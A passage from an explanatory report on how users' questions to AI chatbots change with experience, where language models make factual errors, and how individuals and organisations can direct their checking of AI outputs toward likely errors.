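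## Do experienced users ask harder questions?

Another part of the hypothesis is that people ask an AI system harder or more specialised questions as they gain experience with it. For its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic examined a week of February conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, and estimated the years of schooling needed to understand each prompt. The estimate was almost one year higher for each additional year since the user had signed up.

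Personal conversations also made up a smaller share of the total among people who had joined a year earlier (38%) than among the newest users (44%). The tasks whose users had the longest average tenure included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. Those whose users had the shortest included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

People who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to work on something with Claude over several rounds, and much less likely to hand over a whole task. This may reflect closer supervision, but not necessarily more fact-checking, since someone can revise the wording of an answer several times without checking its facts. Experienced users of Claude Code also let the agent act without approval more often.

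Anthropic's category "validation" covers conversations in which people ask Claude to review their own work, so it doesn't measure how often they check Claude's answers either. Validation rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, but this does not mean that people checked Claude's answers more.

### Why the average moved the other way

Across all conversations on Claude.ai, prompts became slightly simpler over those three months, with their schooling level falling from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. However, the tasks became slightly less likely to be ones a person could do without AI.

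Anthropic notes that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Their arrival can lower the average even if every group's prompts are getting harder, as in this invented example:

| | Share of conversations, November | Years of schooling, November | Share of conversations, February | Years of schooling, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 80% | 12.6 | 60% | 12.7 |
| Newer users | 20% | 10.6 | 40% | 10.7 |
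| Everyone | 100% | 12.2 | 100% | 11.9 |

The real gap between the groups seems smaller than the two years in this example. Anthropic found that prompts from people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 6% higher on the schooling measure, or roughly 0.7 years. With that gap, newer users' share of conversations would have to grow by more than 40 percentage points in three months to lower the average by 0.3 years. So a larger share of newer users probably explains only part of the fall, unless the latest arrivals were also much more casual than earlier ones.

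Coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of school holidays in some countries, and some coding moved from the chat website to tools such as Claude Code. If a developer moved her hardest work to a coding agent, her chat questions would get easier even if the work she gave to AI overall was getting harder.

### Early adopters and people who leave

Anthropic acknowledges that the differences it found between newer and longer-term users may exist because early adopters were already technical, or because some people gave up and left, rather than because people changed what they ask. The departures alone could produce such differences.

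Suppose half the people who join in a given month ask questions that take 10 years of schooling to understand, and the other half ask questions that take 14, so the average is 12. If three quarters of the first group and a quarter of the second leave within a year, the average among those who remain is 13. Users with a year's experience would then seem to ask harder questions than newcomers, by one year of schooling, even though no one's questions had become harder. The difference in departure rates in this example is very large, but a smaller one could have the same effect if early joiners were also more technical.

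Comparisons of how much new and long-standing users check can also be distorted by people quitting the product. People who check a lot will find more errors, which may make them more likely to quit. The long-standing users would then include many people who had never checked much.

### Studies that follow the same users

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They also sampled conversations from all users who had started in that period, and found a clear move from simple questions towards more complex tasks:

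| Share of Copilot tasks | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up simple facts | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for more complex research | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Individual users changed much less than the user base as a whole. The language of their messages became 6–10% more complex, for example, while the change across all users was about three times as large. Most of the overall trend came from later joiners, who behaved differently from earlier ones. Frequent users did more complex and professional work than occasional users, but the two groups already differed in their early conversations.

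Newcomers brought more complex tasks to Copilot but seem to have brought simpler ones to Claude.ai. For both products, the overall trend is a poor guide to how a person's tasks change as they keep using it.

Copilot users also narrowed the kinds of task and subjects they asked about by about 10–30% over the period. This counts against the idea that people keep branching out as they gain experience. But people could still ask harder questions within a subject, and Hicke and Tomlinson's broad categories would not show it. For example, a bookkeeper who came to ask only about tax might move from filing dates to pension treaties. Their study also covered only six months with a 2024 chatbot, and people may have tried harder tasks since then as models improved.

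Some evidence suggests that a new model can unsettle people's habits. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 users of a free chatbot service and found that people settled into a way of phrasing their requests within a few sessions. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment with phrasing again. The study measured wording, not difficulty, so it cannot show whether they also asked harder questions.

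Two studies of donated ChatGPT histories cover longer periods. One, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), compared the first three active months of 449 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. The share in which they mainly sought information fell by 10.6 points, and the share in which they mainly asked ChatGPT to do a task fell by 3.0 points.

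This may be a move towards questions that are harder to check, though it doesn't look like a move towards harder questions. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request that depended on personal details the user had given. For example, one Nigerian user had paid an online seller a large sum, had heard nothing since, and asked what to do. Online fraud isn't a niche subject, and plenty of websites discuss it, but the user can't confirm on any website that a piece of advice suits their own case.

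*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and Europe. Over time, these users asked about a wider range of topics, including more sensitive ones. Conversations about health were 33% more common with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. A wrong answer about health can be harmful even if the question is easy, so by the economic rule people should check such answers more. But the study included only people who had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so it left out people who gave up early.

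ChatGPT's suggestions may also explain some of the change. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A person's mix of questions could therefore shift because ChatGPT suggested the next one, without her trusting it more.

On Claude.ai, long-standing users had fewer personal conversations than newer ones, but an earlier study of ordinary ChatGPT accounts found a different trend. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post about the study, these messages made up a somewhat larger share of later joiners' messages than of earlier joiners', but the differences were small. Newcomers therefore cannot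 explain most of the 20-point rise, and earlier joiners must also have shifted towards uses outside work. The Claude.ai pattern may reflect who adopted Claude early more than how experience changes people.

How much people use AI can matter even if the mix of questions stays the same. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that, among firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it generated grew roughly fourfold by March 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

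Neither study measured difficulty, but both suggest that checking rates might also fall because people ask more questions without having more time to check the answers. If the bookkeeper has time for 20 checks a month and her queries grow from 100 to 400, her checking rate falls from 20% to 5%. With the same error rates, she would accept more than four times as many wrong answers, even if she didn't trust the chatbot more or ask it harder questions.

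### More valuable coding tasks

Coding agents provide the clearest sign that people are giving AI more ambitious work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the average estimated price of a session's work on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while people used the agent more to run software, analyse data and write documents.

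The change in the kinds of work does not explain the rise in value. The estimated value rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, all more than the overall average increase. But the study compares months, not newer users with longer-term ones. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, with an average of fewer than two each, so the sample shows little about how any one person's work changed. New users may have brought more valuable projects, or everyone may have tried bigger ones because the model had improved.

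The fall in debugging also has several possible explanations. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, people may have used it for other work, or they may have noticed fewer of its mistakes, since a developer who hasn't found a bug won't start a session to fix it.

More valuable work isn't necessarily harder, and you can't tell from a task's value or difficulty whether its subject is niche. A freelancer may charge more for building a large but ordinary website than for finding one obscure fault, even if finding the fault takes more skill.

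How long a task would take a person is a more direct guide to difficulty, since Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks. But a quick question can be niche. None of these studies measured how much has been written about the subjects people asked about, so they give only indirect evidence on whether experienced users ask more niche questions. When the bookkeeper moves from tax deadlines to pension treaties, her prompts might need hardly any more schooling to understand, even though the chatbot is wrong ten times as often.

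### Do experienced users succeed more often?

The March 2026 Economic Index also provides the strongest evidence against a growing mismatch. People who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. If experienced users get fewer wrong answers even though they ask harder questions, the move to harder questions need not let more errors through.

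The fall from 5 points to 3 is especially hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If experienced users had brought more of the tasks on which Claude often fails, comparing users on similar tasks should have widened the gap. It narrowed instead, which suggests that they brought slightly more of the tasks on which Claude tends to succeed. They could still have asked harder questions within each kind of task.

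Some users also match the model to the task. Paying customers used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. A user who moves to a stronger model as her questions get harder may not see more errors.

But these success rates can't settle the question, because Claude judged success by reading the conversation, where an error the user didn't notice may leave no sign. Suppose Claude counts one of the bookkeeper's queries as a failure only if she catches the error and mentions it in the chat. At first she catches 2.8 errors per 100 queries, so her measured success rate is 97.2%. A year later she catches 2.2, so the measured rate rises to 97.8%, even though the share of answers that are actually right has fallen from 94.4% to 89%.

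In practice, Claude would recognise some errors without the user's help, but probably not many on subjects it knows little about. But unnoticed errors may not explain all of Anthropic's gap. With the bookkeeper's numbers, they could raise measured success by at most 2.8 points, even if she stopped checking. They could produce a bigger gap if newer users caught and reported many more errors than she did.

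A gap of this size could also appear if less successful users are more likely to leave. If half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, their average is 70%. If half of the less successful group then leave, the average among the remaining users is about 73%. Hicke and Tomlinson's results fit this kind of explanation better than learning, because frequent Copilot users completed more tasks from the start, while individuals improved by 2% at most.

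It is also hard to judge from a transcript whether a conversation succeeded. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, and the two agreed on only 62% of a sample that deliberately included many unusual cases. The researchers' AI classifier often labelled a conversation incomplete because the user had no definite task, for example when someone wrote only "Hi". On a measure like this, experienced users could score higher just by making more specific requests. Anthropic used a different classifier, but a vague request may be hard for any classifier to judge.

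The Claude Code study has a stricter measure, which Anthropic calls verified success. A session counts only if Claude judges that it succeeded and finds firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that match the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. This rules out some false successes, but a session could still count if its code passed the tests with a hidden defect, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

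That study also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, which is different from tenure. An experienced engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value and the month, sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and novices may be less likely to run tests or save their changes in ways that count as evidence of success.

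Even so, the result suggests that experience with an AI tool is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. An experienced user could succeed more often than a newcomer overall and still do badly on questions that go beyond what she knows.

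## Where models err, and whether users can tell

For people to check less where AI answers are more often wrong, error rates must differ between questions. Users could then avoid this mismatch by checking more where errors are more likely, if they can tell where that is.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain why language models state false facts. A model can often work out an answer it has never read, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday any more than a person can.

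Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about a fifth of any further birthday statements from the same kind of text would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. Facts that appear once therefore matter mainly because they indicate how many facts are missing.

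The model has no basis for choosing a date for the missing people. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has had no further training as an assistant, will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong in this case. Their bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

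N is the number of statements in the training text, and the singleton rate is the share of those statements whose fact appears only once. W is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A model with zero miscalibration would then get at least 18% wrong.

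Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and standard training keeps it small. But a developer could build a system that answers only the questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". That system would never be wrong, though it would be badly miscalibrated in this sense, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

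The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training text contains no mistakes, and that people ask about things as often as the text mentions them. Real training text contains mistakes, which would raise the error rate, while patterns would lower it. For example, many tax treaties follow a common template, so a model might guess most of an unfamiliar treaty correctly but get wrong the exceptions the two countries negotiated. The assumption about what people ask matters most for the mismatch. The bound is an average, and someone who asks more about subjects the text seldom mentions should expect more wrong answers than average.

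Companies train base models further before releasing them, and this could teach the models to say when they don't know something. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular AI tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so on average it scores higher than one that declines to answer. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts, and a user could not tell from any one of those answers that it was a guess.

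*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with a related proof, suggests that models are most likely to err on facts that appear only once in their training data. The minutes of a public meeting may contain such facts, while the title of a published article usually appears in many places. The argument therefore predicts errors about what a local council decided in 1987, but it does not explain why a chatbot would cite an article that does not exist.

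### Rare subjects in current models

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often people, places and things appeared in training text and compared this with how accurately models answered trivia questions about them. The models were more accurate on popular subjects than on rare ones, and Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern.

In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They had each model write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars, ranked by views of their Wikipedia pages. The popular subjects included the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, and the rare ones included the Pequonnock River and the Moskvitch 402. A smaller AI model then split each response into 25 to 30 claims and judged whether Wikipedia supported them. The table shows the share of GPT-5's English claims that the smaller model judged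 to be supported, first using only the subject's own page and then adding the results of a Wikipedia search.

| | Popular, own page | Rare, own page | Popular, with search | Rare, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

GPT-5 did worse on rare subjects in every group. The two smaller models did worse still. One of them, Llama-3-8B, got 58% right on popular rivers but only 25% on rare ones.

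An unsupported claim can still be true. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, and the checking model found support for this only after the researchers added pages that link to the storm's own page. Rare subjects tend to have less on their own pages, which makes true claims about them look unsupported. When the researchers added search results, the gap between popular and rare subjects shrank by almost half, mostly because the checking model accepted fewer claims about popular subjects. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the researchers measured it.

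River lengths allow a more direct test because the models' answers can be compared with lengths in a database. GPT-5 was off by an average of 17% for rare rivers and 10% for popular ones, but by only 4% for those in between. The smaller models were off by 63% and 80% for rare rivers. The database was sometimes wrong too. For example, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

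Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects whose Wikipedia pages were very short or unfinished, because they would have had too little to check the answers against. This excluded more than half of the rivers that have an English page, so the test probably understates how often models err on the rarest subjects. The exclusion also suggests that users will find errors on those subjects harder to catch, since the shortage of text for models to learn from also leaves users with little to check against. Rare subjects are also more likely to share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, so someone checking a claim about the one in Argentina could easily read the wrong page.

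### Where the pattern has weakened

GPT-5.4, a newer model, shows a smaller gap in accuracy between popular and unpopular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of a model's statements that were right and the share of known facts that it stated. For GPT-5.4, 76% of statements were right for the least popular subjects and 79% for the most popular. The share of known facts it stated rose much more, from 24% to 39%. So on less popular subjects, GPT-5.4 seems mostly to leave facts out rather than make more errors. DeepSeek V3.2 still had a clear gap in accuracy, with 51% of its statements right for the least popular subjects and 63% for the most popular.

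A chatbot can avoid errors in a general description by leaving things out. But when the bookkeeper asks how a particular treaty taxes a lump-sum pension payment, it can only answer or decline, and the accuracy of its general descriptions doesn't show which it will do. Even if she asks for a general description, she may not know enough about the treaty to notice that a crucial exception is missing.

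*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they reasoned first. Less popular facts were harder to recall, and some facts were harder to recall when asked about in one direction than in the other, such as when the question asked for the author of a book instead of the book by an author. For these models and facts, most errors came from poor recall rather than gaps in the training text, and reasoning first prevented many of them.

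Small models can rank the right answer much lower when they are wrong about a rare fact than when they are wrong about a common one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. In such errors by Mistral-7B, a small open model, the right answer typically ranked sixth among the words it might have produced if the fact was common, and 42nd if it was rare. Any system that sends only low-confidence answers to a reviewer would also miss these errors.

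These findings mainly concern what models remember, and many chatbots can now search the web. Search should help most with rare facts, because the model only has to find the right page and read it correctly. But that page may not exist, and the search may return others that mislead the model. The checking model that Braslavski and colleagues used for Chinese accepted 38% of GPT-5's claims about rivers without search results but only 20% with them, and they think irrelevant passages caused the drop. Such passages could also mislead a chatbot, so search probably narrows the accuracy gap between common and rare subjects without closing it.

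### Hard, specialised and rare questions

Specialised subjects are not always rare in the training text. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models answered almost all of its multiple-choice questions correctly, which few people could do. Their errors clustered in questions on probability calculations and in areas where the science is still changing. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so someone who asked a second chatbot might have taken its agreement as confirmation.

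Some tasks are easy for people but hard for certain models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1. Models receive text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

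Users deciding which answers to check therefore have to consider at least how much people have written about the subject, how much reasoning the question needs, and whether the task has a form that the model handles badly. Newer models have improved in all three areas, but at different rates.

### Longer and more complex tasks

Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report covers a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million requests that customers, mostly businesses, sent to Claude through their own software, all from one week in November 2025. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks whose prompts took less than a high-school education to understand, and at 66% of those that took a college education. The type of task made more difference than its complexity. Claude succeeded 78% of the time when people wanted help managing their personal lives, and 61% when they were developing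 software.

Success fell faster with the length of the task, at least in requests sent through software, from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those that would take more than five. By a straight-line estimate, success would fall to 50% at 3.5 hours for these requests and at about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggests this may be because people on Claude.ai can break up a long task and correct Claude as they go, while each request in the software data was a single prompt and response. If so, the Claude.ai figures already reflect some checking by users and understate how often Claude's first attempt at a complex task is wrong.

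They may understate it for two other reasons. Claude judged its own success, and it may miss more errors on complex tasks. People may also avoid bringing Claude tasks they expect it to fail.

Claude also speeds up complex tasks more than simple ones. Anthropic estimates that it made tasks with high-school-level prompts 9 times faster and those with college-level prompts 12 times faster. Complex tasks still had the larger speedup after Anthropic adjusted for their lower success rate. People therefore have a good reason to bring Claude harder work even if they know that it fails at such work more often.

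### How much the mix of questions matters

The bookkeeper's chatbot was wrong ten times as often on niche questions as on routine ones, but those error rates were invented. The measured differences are much smaller:

| Comparison | Wrong, unsupported or unsuccessful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, simplest prompts and college-level prompts | 30% and 34% | 1.1 |
| Claude in business software, tasks under 1 hour and over 5 hours | 40% and 55% | 1.4 |
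| GPT-5, popular and rare rivers | 26% and 50% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, popular and rare disasters | 12% and 37% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5, popular and rare cars | 23% and 37% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, most and least popular subjects | 21% and 24% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, most and least popular subjects | 37% and 49% | 1.3 |

The harm from a shift toward niche questions depends on the ratio of the model's error rate on niche questions to its error rate on routine ones. If the bookkeeper's mix of routine and niche questions moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the number of wrong answers she gets almost doubles at a ratio of 10, rises by 43% at a ratio of 3, and rises by only 6% at a ratio of 1.2. If her checks catch every error, cutting her checking from half of all answers to a fifth raises undetected errors by 60% at any ratio. At the measured ratios, that fall in checking would do more harm than the shift in questions.

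But these comparisons use broad groups. A rare river in the test still had a reasonably full Wikipedia page, and a college-level prompt might be about a subject that thousands of textbooks cover. Particular kinds of task can differ much more, as the low score on reconciliation in *The Checking Problem* showed.

### What people infer from one answer

Differences in error rates would do less harm if users knew about them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question shapes people's beliefs about whether it will answer another correctly. They call this relationship the human generalization function.

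The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would, and it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

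These results are fairly encouraging because people did not treat success on one question as evidence about everything else, and they seem to learn more from errors than from successes. But the survey showed them the errors. A chatbot user usually has to check an answer to find out that it is wrong, so someone who stops checking may stop learning where the errors are.

People can also accept more errors from a better model if they misjudge where it will succeed. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. After seeing the second model solve advanced problems, she assumes it can do all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of all three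 kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each model on how well the beliefs matched its performance, and gave more weight to its wrong answers for users for whom mistakes matter more. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, for someone willing to use a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. For someone who requires 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

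The high thresholds matter most for checking. If an error wastes 30 minutes of the bookkeeper's time and a check takes one minute, she should accept an answer unchecked only if she thinks it is at least 97% likely to be right. But the differences between models at these thresholds are small, a computer predicted what people would believe, and all eight models are now old. The study is good evidence that a more capable model can mislead its users about its limits, but it is a poor guide to how often current models do so.

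### One general ability

People also tend to think of an AI as having a single general ability. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Two thirds of participants then saw the real scores after every set.

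Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI models about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

Participants noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but they expected its scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's. In fact, the correlations between topics were similar for AI and human partners. After the first round with a less accurate AI, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After 16 sets, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

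Such beliefs could lead the bookkeeper to skip the checks she most needs. Suppose she loses 8 minutes to each error she misses, and a check takes 1 minute and exposes every error. A check is then worth making when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. In her later mix of questions, 11% of answers are wrong overall, but 20% of the niche answers are. If she assumes the 11% average applies to every question, she will check nothing, including the niche answers, which are worth checking.

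The people in this experiment had better feedback than most chatbot users get. They saw accurate scores after every set, four times for each topic, and still misjudged the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But this was a single study of trivia questions, using models from before 2023. People who use AI in their own field every day might learn more, at least about the topics they keep checking.

### Difficulty as a guide

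If people can't remember a model's record on each topic, they may judge whether it will be right by how hard the question looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. But people expected it to do worse on problems that are harder for people, though the accuracy they predicted fell with difficulty about half as steeply as it did when they made predictions about another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

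In a second experiment, people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on the first set and 23% on the second. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the second set. After 60 choices, 34% of people still chose the AI for both sets if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

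People who chose the AI for both sets had inferred from its success on hard problems that it was also better on easy ones. They got 66% of the problems right overall, but could have got 72%. So people can rely on an AI too much even when they see every result, but the two groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

How an error looks also affects trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. Some were understandable, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were bizarre, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Of those who saw the bizarre mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. A silly arithmetic mistake would probably make the bookkeeper more cautious than a plausible wrong answer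 about a tax treaty would, even if the wrong answer cost her much more.

Relying on difficulty is sensible if models err more on hard questions, and most do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that several families of models did better on tasks people find easy, but users couldn't count on error-free answers at any level of difficulty. According to a news release about the study, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, people could recognise hard tasks but often still accepted wrong answers to them, even when they had the option of saying they weren't sure. The researchers saw similar weaknesses in some leading 2024 models. Models have improved a lot since then, but in 2026 experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues,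 people still had trouble recognising errors, even when they took some care to check.

A question's difficulty is an even poorer guide to how rarely people write about its subject. For the bookkeeper, finding the tax rate in a treaty is no harder than finding the domestic rate, because she would look up both. The treaty question is risky because people have written little about it, and she can't see that directly. She may grow suspicious if she has never heard of the treaty, but a specialist who works with it every day might find the question ordinary and miss this warning.

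Experience with AI may not help much either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about money, such as how much risk to take. Participants' predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's choices, and those with more AI experience did not predict its choices any better. This counts against the idea that people learn how an AI behaves just by using it. But the decisions had no right answers, so the experiment does not show whether experienced users are better at predicting errors.

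### Documents and code

Some outputs may look too finished to question. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January. About 12% of them produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, the share of users who did each of the following differed from the share in other conversations:

| What users did in the chat | Difference in percentage points |
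|---|---|
| Made their goal clear | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People put more effort into saying what they wanted, but they questioned the result less. People may make a similar shift from checking to planning as they gain experience with coding agents. Anthropic suggests that people may think polished work needs no further questions, and it finds the pattern noteworthy because Claude struggles most with complex tasks. In its January Economic Index, Anthropic also found that people on Claude.ai gave Claude slightly more freedom to make decisions on more complex tasks.

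These findings fit the idea that people check less where errors are more likely, but neither tests it directly. Conversations that produce a document are not necessarily more complex than those that don't, and Anthropic did not compare the error rates of the two groups. Someone designing the look of a web page may have few facts to check. People who give Claude more freedom during a task may still check the result carefully afterwards.

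As Anthropic warns, these figures also miss checks outside the chat, such as running a program, testing an app or showing a draft to a colleague, so people who make documents or code may not check less overall. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who accept the first answer and leave. Those people may check the least, or they may do all their checking elsewhere.

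## Sending checks to where errors are likely

People often can't tell which answers are wrong, so an organisation may do better to decide in advance which outputs someone must check. A set of rules for this is called an oversight protocol. It can use information that a single user rarely has, such as the system's error rate on each kind of question across thousands of outputs.

### Placing 200 checks

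Suppose an accounting firm gets 10,000 AI outputs a month. Of these, 9,000 are routine, with 1% wrong, and 1,000 are niche, with 15% wrong. That makes 90 routine errors and 150 niche ones. The firm can check 200 of the outputs, and each check finds any error in the output.

If the firm divides its checks in proportion to volume, it checks 180 routine outputs and 20 niche ones and finds about 5 errors. If it checks 200 niche outputs instead, it finds about 30. A niche check is 15 times as likely to find an error, however many niche outputs the firm has already checked. To find the most errors, it should therefore check every niche output before any routine ones.

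The advantage would disappear if a niche check took 15 times as long, if a routine error did 15 times as much damage, or if niche checks caught fewer than about 7% of errors.

Placing checks well can't make up for having too few. After the firm finds 30 errors, 210 remain. To catch half the errors, it would need 800 checks on niche outputs, or 5,000 spread in proportion to volume.

### Estimating the overall error rate

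The firm may also want to know what share of all its outputs are wrong, for example to decide whether to keep using the system. It can't learn this by checking only niche outputs, because it would find 15% of them wrong whether the error rate on routine outputs stayed at 1% or rose to 5%.

For the most precise estimate, the firm can use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Each group gets checks in proportion to

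number of outputs in the group × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

The square root measures how much outputs in the group vary between right and wrong. If nearly all of them are right, a few checks are enough to estimate the group's error rate well. But a large group affects the overall rate more, so it needs more checks. The formula gives about 895 for routine outputs and 357 for niche ones, so 143 of the 200 checks go to routine outputs and 57 to niche ones.

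| Division of 200 checks | Routine / niche | Errors found | Typical error in the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to volume | 180 / 20 | 4.8 | 1.0 points |
| Neyman allocation | 143 / 57 | 10.0 | 0.9 points |
| Mostly niche | 20 / 180 | 27.2 | 2.0 points |
| Only niche | 0 / 200 | 30.0 | No estimate |

Neyman allocation finds only a third as many errors as checking niche outputs alone, and its estimate is only slightly better than the one from checking by volume. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found an even smaller gain when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a set of test questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and made 200 checks. Their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points when they allocated checks by volume and 2.41 points when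 they used Neyman allocation. It was off by 4.56 points when they gave every group the same number of checks, because many of the checks went to very small groups.

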